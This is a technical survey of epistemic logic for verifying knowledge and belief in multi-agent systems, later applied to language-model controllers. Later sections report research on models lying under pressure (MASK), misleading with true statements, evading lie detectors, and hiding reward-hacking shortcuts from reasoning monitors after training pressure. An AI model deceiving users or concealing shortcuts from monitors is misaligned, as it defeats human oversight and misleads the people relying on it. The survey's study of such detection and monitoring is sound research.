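But the merged relation can lose some of the KD45 conditions. Suppose the engineer merges the readings ok and none, so that w1 and w2 become one state, Safe, and w3 becomes Unsafe. Both states are accessible from Safe, because w1 leads to itself and w2 leads to w3. But only Unsafe is accessible from Unsafe, so the relation is no longer Euclidean. In Safe, C does not believe that the tank is unsafe, but it considers possible a state in which it does. The merger also breaks a principle from the companion paper, *Modeling Belief in Dynamic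 Systems, Part II*, that an agent which believes φ knows that it believes φ. In Unsafe, C believes that the tank is unsafe but does not know that it believes this, because it cannot distinguish Unsafe from Safe, where it lacks that belief.

This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the proof uses none of the three conditions. If a tool assumes that they hold, the engineer can restore them by giving C the same accessible states throughout each of its merged classes, provided C originally treated only states with its own local state as possible. In this example, the engineer would make Safe accessible from Unsafe. The guarantee still holds because the change only adds possibilities, but in Unsafe, C no longer believes that the tank is unsafe.

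### Belief as truth in the most plausible states

Designers can rank all states by plausibility instead of listing the accessible states for every reading. Agent i then believes φ if φ is true in the most plausible of the states it cannot distinguish from the current one. The ranking also determines *conditional beliefs*. Agent i believes φ conditional on ψ, written B_i^ψ φ, if φ is true in the most plausible of these indistinguishable states where ψ is true.

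Friedman and Halpern's example is a circuit with five logic gates that adds three bits. The agent sees the inputs and outputs, and considers a state more plausible the fewer faulty gates it contains. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the circuit should output the sum bit 0 and the carry bit 1, but the agent sees 1 and 0 instead. A single fault can explain both errors only if it is in gate X1, which feeds both outputs, so the agent believes that X1 is faulty. If X1 works, the explanations with the fewest faults are that X2 and either A2 or O1 are faulty. Conditional on X1 working, the agent therefore believes that X2 is faulty.

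Merging does not always preserve requirements about this kind of belief. Suppose C ranks every state with a safe tank above every state with an unsafe one, and the engineer merges the readings none and alarm. This merger did not affect R1, the requirement that C know the tank is safe whenever the reading is ok.

| Present state | Reading | Most plausible state, full model | Most plausible state, merged model |
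|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | ok | w1 (safe) | w1 (safe) |
| w2 or w3 | none | w2 (safe) | w2 (safe) |
| w4 | alarm | w4 (unsafe) | w2 (safe) |

At w4, the controller in the full model knows that the tank is unsafe, but the controller in the merged model believes that it is safe. If the controller opened the valve regardless of the reading, AG(open → B_C safe) would be true in the merged model and false in the full one. The knowledge version, AG(open → K_C safe), would be false in both.

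Merging has still only added possibilities, but this kind of belief depends only on the most plausible ones, and an added possibility can displace them. Once w2 is among C's possibilities in w4, w4 is no longer one of the most plausible, so it no longer affects what C believes there.

Friedman and Halpern discuss two standard rules for conditional belief that show which beliefs survive merging. Under the OR rule, an agent that believes φ conditional on ψ, and also conditional on χ, believes φ conditional on "ψ or χ". Merging two readings replaces "the reading is none" and "the reading is alarm" with "the reading is none or alarm", so C keeps any belief it had under both, as long as the merger creates no new states. Under *cautious monotonicity*, an agent that learns something it already believed keeps its other beliefs. In the merged class C believes that the reading is none and that the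 tank is safe, so in the full model it also believes the tank is safe when the reading is none. The rule doesn't determine what C believes when the reading is alarm.

More generally, if the ranking can compare any two states, a belief in the merged model carries over to every original reading that occurs in at least one of the most plausible states. An engineer can test a proposed merger for this.

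Friedman and Halpern's own definition of belief suggests another remedy. They say that an agent believes φ if it *knows* that φ is more plausible than ¬φ. An agent can be unsure what is plausible, like someone who does not know that it seldom rains in San Francisco in summer. The engineer can therefore keep a separate ranking for each original reading. In the merged class, C considers two rankings possible, one with w2 above w3 and one that contains only w4. C believes that the tank is safe only if safe is more plausible than unsafe in both rankings. This is not the case, so AG(open → B_C safe) is correctly false. Belief again depends on all of the agent's possibilities, so positive requirements carry over.

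### Exact reductions for plausibility

Requirements that contain B both positively and negatively need an exact reduction, and so do most requirements about conditional belief. Bisimulation provides one for knowledge, but finding the right version for conditional belief took several attempts. Demey proposed a definition in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2010) that compares the most plausible states for every formula that could serve as a condition. There are infinitely many such formulas, and Demey found the definition unsatisfactory.

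*Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, 2015) shows that an obvious alternative, treating "at least as plausible as" like any other relation between states, keeps too many states apart. In the tank example, suppose C considers three states possible: a safe one, a less plausible unsafe one, and a still less plausible safe one with the same basic facts as the first. The unsafe state is more plausible than the third state but not the first, so ordinary bisimulation separates the two safe states. Yet no conditional belief can reveal the difference. Any condition that is true in the third state is also true in the first, so the third is never among the most plausible states that meet the condition.

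Andersen and colleagues therefore compare groups of matching states by the most plausible member of each group. They prove that two states are bisimilar in this sense exactly when the same formulas about knowledge and conditional belief are true in both, provided that no agent considers infinitely many states possible at once. In their two-agent example, the reduction shrinks a model from five states to three.

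The same reduction can also change *degrees of belief*. An agent believes φ to degree 0 if φ is true in the most plausible layer of states, to degree 1 if it is true in the top two layers, and so on. Merging the two safe states removes a layer, so a belief that depends on states further down can change degree. Andersen and colleagues avoid this by counting layers only after merging the states that match.

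*Bisimulation for conditional modalities* (Baltag and Ciná, 2016) gives a more general definition, which uses a function that selects the most relevant states from any set and requires the selections from corresponding sets to match. This definition also covers beliefs based on evidence, and on finite models it again coincides with agreement on every formula. It uses no formulas apart from basic facts, but testing it directly would be slow because a model with n states has 2^n sets of states.

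### Belief as high probability

Belief can also mean having a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. In *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic (Extended Abstract)*, van der Meyden and Patra (2016) calculate an agent's probability for φ by starting with a probability for every set of runs and conditioning on the agent's local state. They assume that agents know the time, because such probabilities are harder to define for agents that don't.

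Suppose the gauge has a green light and a yellow light, which appear equally often. The tank is safe 99% of the time when the light is green and 92% of the time when it is yellow, and the controller opens the valve in both cases. This violates AG(open → Pr_C(safe) ≥ 0.95), because C's probability that the tank is safe is 0.92 when the light is yellow. If the engineer merges the two lights, that probability becomes (0.99 + 0.92)/2 = 0.955 whichever light appears, and the requirement holds.

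The merged probability is a weighted average over the original local states l:

> Pr(φ | class) = Σ Pr(l | class) · Pr(φ | l)

If the average reaches the threshold, at least one of the original values does, but the others can be far below it. Suppose the light is green 99% of the time and otherwise shows an alarm that only an unsafe tank triggers. The merged probability of a safe tank is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A controller that opens the valve during an alarm would then pass a check of the merged model.

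Averaging can also hide a leak. Van der Meyden and Patra point out that an attacker may already know that some passwords, such as 123456, are common. A security requirement should therefore be that the attacker's probabilities do not change. But suppose a tank's condition is constant. If the engineer merges all of V's local states at each moment, V's probability that the tank is unsafe never changes in the model, however much V's bit reveals.

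Requirements of certainty, which have the form Pr_i(φ) = 1, do survive merging, like those about knowledge. This is because an average of probabilities is 1 only if every value in it is 1, provided that each local state has a positive probability. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that certainty and knowledge coincide for branching-time formulas, but not for every formula about a single run. For example, if a silent gauge has a 10% chance of giving a reading at each step, C is certain that it will eventually give one, but does not know this, because the gauge could stay silent forever, even though the probability of that is zero.

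When a requirement sets a minimum probability, the engineer can record the lowest probability in each class instead of the average. For the two lights this is 0.92, so the requirement correctly fails. If φ mentions beliefs, the engineer counts only the states in which the merged model makes φ true. This can underestimate the probability but never overestimate it. When a requirement sets a maximum, such as "V is never more than 90% sure that the tank is unsafe", the engineer records the highest probability instead. The engineer can then use the merged model to prove a secrecy requirement, much as must possibilities allow in a three-valued model. It is hard, however, to find bounds on the original probabilities without building the full model.

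Thresholds cause a further problem even without merging. As Friedman and Halpern note, two facts can each have a probability above one half while their conjunction does not. Suppose ten independent tanks are each safe with probability 0.99, and the threshold for belief is 0.95. C then believes of each tank that it is safe, but does not believe that all ten are, because the probability of that is only about 0.90. An engineer therefore can't verify a requirement that C believe all the tanks are safe by checking C's belief about each tank separately.

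### What a program can check about probabilities

The cautious way to check a limit on V's suspicions, such as AG(Pr_V(unsafe) ≤ 0.9), is to assume that V has perfect recall. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that under this assumption no program can decide, for every finite system, whether an agent's probability for a basic fact ever exceeds a given limit. Checking what V knows is decidable, because a finite model has only finitely many sets of states that V might consider possible. For probabilities, the checker must also track how likely each state is, and there can be infinitely many possible values. Their proof encodes an automaton that moves randomly between states as it reads a word. Each observation is a letter, and the agent's probability equals the chance that the automaton accepts the word so far.

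The situation is less clear when agents have a clock instead of perfect recall. A program that could always tell whether an agent's probability ever equals a given number would solve the *Skolem problem*, which asks whether a sequence of numbers ever reaches zero if each is a fixed linear combination of the previous few. That problem had been open for about eighty years when van der Meyden and Patra wrote. The tools available in 2016 handled only formulas about a limited number of steps ahead.

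A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by resolving the uncertainty inside each abstract action. *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains* (Hofmann and Belle, 2022) describes a robot whose sonar is right 80% of the time and whose moves cover the intended distance 60% of the time. The simplified model has two locations, near the wall and far from it, and one action, "go to". Each "go to" stands for a loop in which the robot moves and measures until it is certain that it has arrived, so averaging cannot mislead anyone. Driving to the wall and back takes two actions in the simplified model and can take more than a dozen moves and measurements in the detailed one. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) defines a bisimulation that links such pairs of models and lets the simpler one omit probabilities.

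### Beliefs stored as sentences

An agent with a *belief base* stores its beliefs as a list of sentences. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) call the stored sentences explicit beliefs, and everything that follows from them implicit beliefs. If C stores "the reading is ok" and "if the reading is ok, the tank is safe", it implicitly believes that the tank is safe, even if it has never drawn that conclusion. A state is accessible to C if every sentence in C's base is true there.

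An explicit belief is a fact about the agent's local state. If that fact has the same truth value in all the merged states, both "V stores the secret" and "V does not store the secret" carry over. An engineer can therefore prove in a merged model that V never stores the secret, but V might still be able to deduce it.

For implicit beliefs, the engineer can merge two local states with different bases by keeping only the sentences they share. Whatever follows from the shared sentences also follows from each original base, so positive requirements carry over if the model keeps every fact that those sentences mention. Combining the bases would be a mistake, because together they can imply something that neither implies alone. For example, if one contains only "the reading is ok" and the other only "if the reading is ok, the tank is safe", the combined base implies that the tank is safe. Keeping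 only shared sentences can lose many beliefs that both states hold, since a base that stores "p and q" shares no sentences with one that stores p and q separately.

Lorini and Rozplokhas also give each sentence a weight. An implicit belief has strength k if the agent could give up any sentences with a total weight of up to k and still deduce it. When merging, the engineer should keep the lower of a sentence's two weights, for the same reason as with probabilities. In a group's base, a sentence's weight is the sum of the weights the members give it, and the base may be inconsistent. The weight the group would have to give up to make its base consistent measures how much the members disagree.

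### When agents change their minds

*Belief revision* concerns how agents should change their beliefs when they learn something that may contradict what they already believe. The standard rules, named AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, date from 1985. One requires the agent to believe the new information. Another requires the agent to add the information without giving up any beliefs if it contradicts none of them.

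A merger that preserves an agent's present beliefs can still change how it revises them. Two agents may both believe that gate X1 is faulty, while only one of them would suspect X2 on learning that X1 works. A requirement about what an agent will believe after learning such a fact therefore depends on the agent's conditional beliefs, which Andersen and colleagues' reduction preserves.

With several agents, revising one agent's beliefs should not change the others'. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, adapt the AGM rules to a single model that contains every agent's beliefs, which is what planning programs use. Suppose agent a learns p and agent b does not notice. Then b's beliefs about a should stay the same. To add a's new belief, Thielscher and Son keep the old model for b, make a copy for a in which a no longer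 considers ¬p possible, and add a new state to represent the actual situation. A model with n states grows to 2n + 1, so ten steps would turn 4 states into 5,119, though exact merging can limit this growth.

If agent a previously considered only ¬p possible, this construction leaves it with no possibilities and so with contradictory beliefs, which revision must avoid. Thielscher and Son show that a simple method, *full-meet revision*, satisfies all their versions of the AGM rules and all but one of their rules for repeated revision. Under classical full-meet revision, an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs keeps only the new information and its consequences, so the AGM rules alone do not guarantee that an agent keeps much of what it believed. When Thielscher and Son test whether one set of beliefs includes another, they compare only what each agent believes about basic facts.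 Two models can therefore pass the test in both directions and still differ in what agent a believes about agent b's beliefs.

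## Is the knowledge in the model what an AI system knows or believes?

Suppose a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes over as the tank's controller, C. It receives the gauge readings as text and operates the valve by writing commands. Before an engineer can apply the truth clause for K_C, someone has to decide what C's local state is. (From here on, "network" means the language model and "model" means the formal description of the whole system.)

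A network reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its *context* is all the text it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of any tools. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a series of layers recalculates these lists, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. These numbers are the network's *activations*. The network predicts the next token using only the last token's list at the last layer (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after training. In a standard network, information from one conversation therefore reaches the next only if another program stores it and puts it into the new context.

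### Four candidates for the local state

Suppose the tank's condition cannot change. In the morning the gauge read ok, and the network saved this reading in a notes file. In the afternoon the gauge is silent, and the network starts a new conversation that contains only the current reading.

| What counts as C's local state | Does C know that the tank is safe? |
|---|---|
| The context | No, because an unsafe tank can produce the same context. |
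| The context and the notes file | Yes, because only a safe tank produces the reading ok. |
| The activations, once C has opened the file | Only if no unsafe tank ever leads to the same activations. |
| The written reasoning "The gauge is silent, so I will wait" | No, because C could write the same with an unsafe tank. |

The notes file is a form of memory, so the cautious choice is again to leave it out of C's knowledge when C must know something, and to count everything C could look up as known when C must not know something.

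Activations contain no information that the context lacks, because the network calculates them from the context and its fixed weights. They could contain less, but two different contexts almost always produce slightly different activations, even if the difference has no effect on what the network writes. Any difference counts under the truth clause, however small, so using all the activations gives nearly the same result as using the context. To get a different notion of knowledge, someone has to decide which activations to treat as alike.

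Many networks write out their reasoning before they answer. If we treat this text alone as the local state, it determines what a reader of the reasoning could know. But the text may not record everything the network computes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models.

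The context is the most practical choice, since an engineer can read it and describe how it arises. K_C φ then means that φ is true in every situation that could have produced this context. This depends on the information available to C, not on its weights. If C only reads a log of the gauge, an untrained network with the same log in its context knows, by this definition, exactly as much as a trained one.

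### What the context implies and what the network works out

Suppose C's context contains the number 8,633 and the information that it is the product of two primes. The primes are 89 and 97 in every reachable state, so C knows them. By the same argument, C would know the prime factors of a 600-digit product even if it had no practical way to compute them. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent in the model knows everything that follows from what it knows.

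Fagin and colleagues' 1995 book covers the two standard replies. *Awareness logic* gives each agent a set of formulas that it is aware of. The agent *explicitly* knows φ if K_i φ is true and φ is in this set. C might then know that the number is a product of two primes without explicitly knowing that 89 is one of them. The modeller has to supply the set, because the logic does not determine what belongs in it. Nobody has such a set for a network's weights, but a separate program can keep one for a conversation. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for each participant.

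*Algorithmic knowledge* replaces the set with an algorithm that takes the agent's local state and a formula and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent knows φ algorithmically if the algorithm returns "yes" for φ. An algorithm that tries every divisor up to 1,000 will find the divisor 89, but will usually return "don't know" for a 600-digit product. The algorithm is *sound* if it returns "yes" only when K_i φ is true and "no" only when K_i φ is false.

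For a language model, the obvious algorithm is to add a question to the context asking whether φ is true and run the network to get its answer. Networks sometimes give confident wrong answers, so this algorithm is not sound, and a "yes" shows at most that the network believes φ.

If the algorithm always gives the same answer in the same local state, that answer is a basic fact about the state. Both "yes" and its absence then survive merging under the same conditions as a sentence in a belief base. This makes algorithmic ignorance easier to preserve than ignorance in the sense of K, but it is a weaker guarantee, because a better algorithm might find the answer.

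### Why proofs of ignorance apply to any network

Suppose the vendor V is a network whose local state is its context, and an engineer proves R2, that V never knows the tank is unsafe. Then every context V can have while the tank is unsafe also occurs in some reachable state where the tank is safe, so no calculation on that context can determine whether the tank is safe. The proof therefore still holds if V's owner replaces the network with a far more capable one.

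The proof has limits, however:

- It covers only the contexts in the model. A more capable network might find a way to query the maintenance database, which would give it contexts that the engineer never considered.
- If the secret was in the training text, the weights may reveal it. The engineer then has to count them as part of the local state and include states in which the training text was different.
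- Like any requirement stated with K, it rules out certainty but not a good guess, and a better network may guess better from the same context.

A proof that C knows something gives limited assurance about what C will do. Proving R1, that C knows the tank is safe whenever the reading is ok, shows that C has enough information to open the valve safely. C might still leave the valve shut, or open it when the gauge is silent.

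The reverse inference, from correct behaviour to knowledge, does work. By Moses's principle, if C opens the valve only when the tank is safe, C knows that the tank is safe whenever it opens the valve. Networks usually choose tokens partly at random, so the context may not determine whether C writes "open". But if C can write it in one state, it can also write it in every other state with the same context, so the tank must be safe in all of them. Correct behaviour in every reachable state therefore proves that the information was in the context, but does not show how the network used it.

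### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Researchers have tried to find out what a network believes by examining its activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that takes some of the activations, but not the text, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers feed the network statements they know to be true or false, record the activations for the last token at some layer, and adjust the probe until it outputs high numbers for true statements and low numbers for false ones.

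Azaria and Mitchell published an early version in 2023, using about 6,000 statements on six subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger network, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

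| Test | Accuracy, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated facts, after training without negations | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after training that included the original facts and negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

About half of the statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Probes trained without negations did worse. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that usually accompanies truth in the training statements. For example, a probe that reacts to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would be right about the original sentence and wrong about its negation.

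More varied training statements help but cannot remove the problem, because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth is settled, and these also tend to be easy to verify online or widely believed. The probe may have learned to detect any of these properties.

Some critics argue that networks have no beliefs because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system may track the truth as a means to another goal, just as humans form many true beliefs although evolution selected them for reproduction. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that the question is still disputed and set it aside, because their concern is how such systems affect others. An engineer who wants to verify B_C safe has to answer it, because the formula must have a truth value in every state.

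### Four standards for a belief

In their 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that something inside a network should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the network ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its values for related statements fit together. If "the tank is safe" scores high, "the tank is not safe" should score low, and rephrasing a statement should make little difference.
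- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for every subject, whether tanks, cities or numbers.
- *Use*: the network relies on it when choosing what to write.

All four are matters of degree, and none is enough alone. Burns and colleagues, for instance, trained a probe to be coherent without telling it which statements were true. But "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true", so a coherent probe may have found either one.

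Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe has found by changing the network's activations and checking whether its output changes. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a network whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. They then imagine shifting the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the network now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using what the probe had found. Herrmann and Levinstein considered such tests promising but said that nobody had comprehensive ones, partly because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways, as when an accurate belief helps a liar as well as an honest speaker.

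They also found weak evidence against uniformity. In Marks and Tegmark's work, the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negated sentences.

### What newer probes show

Probes have become much more accurate on clear-cut statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that correctly classified 94% of unambiguous test statements using a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. Researchers also test more carefully whether a probe works beyond its training data. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains probes on 1,600 statements from four areas, which are translations, number comparisons, general facts and cities. It keeps a probe only if, on the training data, a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a false one at least 95% of the time. It also trains on three areas and tests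 on the fourth, leaving out each area in turn.

It is still hard to say what a successful probe measures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe to networks playing characters from other eras. The probe was trained on plain sentences and worked almost as well on text formatted as a chat, but the paper warns that it may track how likely or coherent a statement is. The paper also reports a separate pattern for falsehoods that people of the era believed, nearly at right angles to the one for truth. This suggests that the network can represent "people believed this" and "this is true" separately, which partly eases one of Levinstein and Herrmann's worries.

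A network may also have no single belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews a study in which a probe for accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the confidence that networks express. In another study it reviews, a network's activations sometimes encoded the correct answer while the network wrote a wrong one. In the paper's own experiments, a probe's reading changed during conversations with the network Qwen2.5-7B, following whichever answer the network kept. A reading taken at the start of a conversation may therefore be out of date by the time the network acts.

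The important case for safety is a network that has learned to deceive. *Did you lie?* tests lie detectors on 13 networks trained to lie, whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believe the opposite of what they tell the user. The detectors worked better on more capable networks when researchers only instructed the networks to lie, but every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on networks trained to lie.

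Even a perfect detector of false statements would not catch every deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some open-source networks can reliably mislead without stating anything false. If V's network tells a buyer "the gauge has raised no alarm today" without mentioning that the gauge is broken, a lie detector would miss the deception because the statement is true.

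### Asking the network under different conditions

Another approach is to ask the network what it believes when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with about 1,500 test cases, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the network a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client.
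2. In separate conversations, researchers ask about the same claim three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the network has no belief.
3. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, it counts as a lie.

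This separates honesty from accuracy. A network that wrongly believes the rate was below 5%, and still says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 networks, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Of the ten networks from 2024 and early 2025 that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. Both are long outdated. The main honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a network that refused every request would get a perfect score. No network was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question, refused or had no clear belief in at least 27%.

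In epistemic logic, the neutral question and the pressure prompt are different contexts, so the test measures a belief in one local state and attributes it to another. Ren and colleagues try to justify this by excluding prompts that contain new evidence about the claim. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that no prompt can fully solve the problem, because a network may base its answer on anything the prompt includes or leaves out. Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos 5 faced a similar difficulty, because what other copies of the network recognised in separate pieces of evidence does not prove what the original recognised during its task.

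One of MASK's six categories avoids this difficulty. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the instructions in this category privately give the network the relevant facts and encourage it to give the user a false account. The test asks no neutral questions because the facts are already in the context. The engineer can therefore apply K, treating the context as the local state. This shows only that the facts were available to the network, not that it took them in.

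### Using a probe in a formula

A probe's reading can serve as a basic fact without any theory of belief. If the engineer fixes a threshold, "the probe for 'safe' reads above 0.5" is true or false in every state and depends only on C's activations. Merging states preserves this fact if its value is the same throughout each class. The engineer can then write AG(open → reading above 0.5), but this formula constrains only the probe's reading. To replace "reading above 0.5" with B_C safe, the engineer must also assume that, in every reachable state, the reading is above 0.5 exactly when C believes that the tank is safe.

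None of the probes above has evidence to support a premise this strong. AG covers every reachable state, so a single state where the probe is wrong can invalidate the result. If a probe is right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right at every one of 100 steps is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%. High accuracy on test statements is therefore no substitute for a bound that covers the contexts C will encounter, including long conversations and deliberate attempts to confuse it.

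The engineer would also need to show that the readings are coherent. If the readings for "the tank is safe" and "the tank is not safe" can both be above 0.5, C would have contradictory beliefs, which KD45 rules out. The readings also have to reflect something that C uses, or the formula would not help explain why C opens the valve. The engineer would have to show all of this again after any further training, because training changes the activations.

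A probe that can withhold judgement allows a weaker premise. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes such a probe, which allows for statements that are neither true nor false to the network. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often the probe is wrong on data similar to its calibration data. An engineer could treat an unclear reading as undefined in a three-valued model. But the preservation theorems for such models assume that definite values are always correct, and conformal prediction only limits the average error rate.

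### When training changes the written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to interpret than activations, but training can change how much it reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the network's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures for this small run, which was not part of any product:

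| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the network discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change.

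The 61% figure measures how often certain words appeared, not how many shortcuts the network mentioned. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the network did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in word frequency would then come from the network using fewer of these words even when it mentioned a shortcut.

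A monitor that records only whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut never knows that the network took none, because some shortcuts went unmentioned even before training. The knowledge operator therefore gives the same answer before and after training, although the monitor has become much less useful. Probabilities do show the change. If the network at first takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks, and never mentions one that it did not take, the chance that it took a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none is 1.2% before training and about 5% after.

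Networks can also differ in how well they control their written reasoning when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any network current in October 2026, and that nobody knew it when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

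## What can be checked today in systems built on neural networks?

Engineers can prove some properties of systems that contain neural networks, but they can't prove what a language model believes, because no probe is reliable enough. If a network is small, a program can check it together with a model of its surroundings. Large language models are too big for that, so engineers check the ordinary software through which the model acts, or monitor each run as it happens. Nearly all of these tools test requirements about actions, though some of their results also show whether requirements about knowledge are met.

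### Small networks in modelled surroundings

Lomuscio, who helped develop several of the three-valued methods, has also worked on agents controlled by neural networks. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that perceive through a neural network and choose their actions by conventional rules. The paper's logic describes what groups of these agents can achieve within a limited number of steps.

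Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) add memory to the agent in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its network computes an action and a new *hidden state*, a list of numbers that carries information to the next step. The environment's state is also a list of numbers, and the same action in the same state can have different results, for example because of wind. Requirements are formulas of linear-time logic built from inequalities, such as "the pole leans by less than 5 degrees".

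Such a system has infinitely many states, so the tool cannot label them one by one. It first uses *bound propagation*, which calculates a range for every number and carries the ranges forward from step to step. This is fast, but it over-approximates because it does not track how the numbers depend on each other. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' examples, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1. At each step it adds their difference (second minus first, or 0 if that is negative) to a running total and subtracts their sum, never letting the total fall below 0. The difference can be as large as 1 and the sum as small as 0, so bound propagation gives an upper bound of 3 for the total after three steps. In fact the difference never exceeds the sum, so the total stays at 0. When the ranges are too wide to prove a requirement, the tool switches to mixed-integer linear programming, a slower, exact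 method that keeps these dependencies.

| Task | Network | Steps covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | two layers of 16 units | unlimited | proved in under 12 seconds |
| Land a spacecraft in wind | two layers of 32 units | 10 | 396 to 553 seconds per check |
| Move 2 or 4 agents to landmarks | two layers of 8 units per agent | up to 9 | time grows almost exponentially with the steps |

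For five steps of the landing task, the new method took 50 seconds, while a 2019 method by Akintunde, Lomuscio and others took 8,649. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a program can always determine whether a system meets a requirement about a limited number of steps, but that no program can always do so for requirements about unlimited time.

Neither logic has a knowledge operator K_i, but the 2025 tool can still establish some requirements about knowledge. The agent's local state (its observation and hidden state) determines its action. So, by Moses's principle, a proof that a neural controller opens the valve only when the tank is safe also proves AG(open → K_C safe).

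Checking other positive requirements would need an extension, which looks feasible for a limited number of steps. To refute "C knows that the tank is safe whenever the reading is ok", the solver would look for two runs that end with the same observation and hidden state, one with the reading ok and the other with an unsafe tank. This takes roughly twice as many variables as a search for one run. Ignorance requirements are harder to check, because proving R2 means showing that every run that ends with an unsafe tank has a matching run, and a single search for a solution cannot show that.

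None of this is close to working for language models, which have billions of weights. He and colleagues cite a 2026 result on a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one input can take memory exponential in the network's size.

### Rules for the software around a language model

A language model acts through *tools*, which are functions that other software runs on its behalf, such as looking up an order or sending a payment. That software can inspect each call and refuse it. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, argue that engineers should write specifications for the whole arrangement of instructions, tools, memory and network, much as they do for other programs. They list 21 examples, including three about knowledge or belief. In the notation of epistemic logic, these come out roughly as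 follows:

| Specification | Formula | K or B | Barke and Murali's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an irreversible action, the agent's belief in its justification follows from earlier plans. | AG(act → B_i justified) | positive | between an extension of current practice and speculation |
| The agent drops a belief once it has seen evidence against it. | AG(evidence against φ → ¬B_i φ) | negative | speculation |
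| Agents commit to a joint plan only if each knows it and knows that the other does. | AG(commit → K_1 K_2 plan ∧ K_2 K_1 plan) | positive | speculation |

Ten of the 21 rules are typical of existing work, and most of those ten are about permissions, resources and the order of actions. Barke and Murali label only two rules purely as speculation, the ones about contradicted beliefs and shared plans. Merging does not preserve the rule about contradicted beliefs, because B occurs negatively in it.

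*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and also finds that temporal logic dominates current practice. The paper itself defines a safety property as a temporal formula that a single sequence of actions either satisfies or violates. Such formulas cannot express the requirement that an agent not know something.

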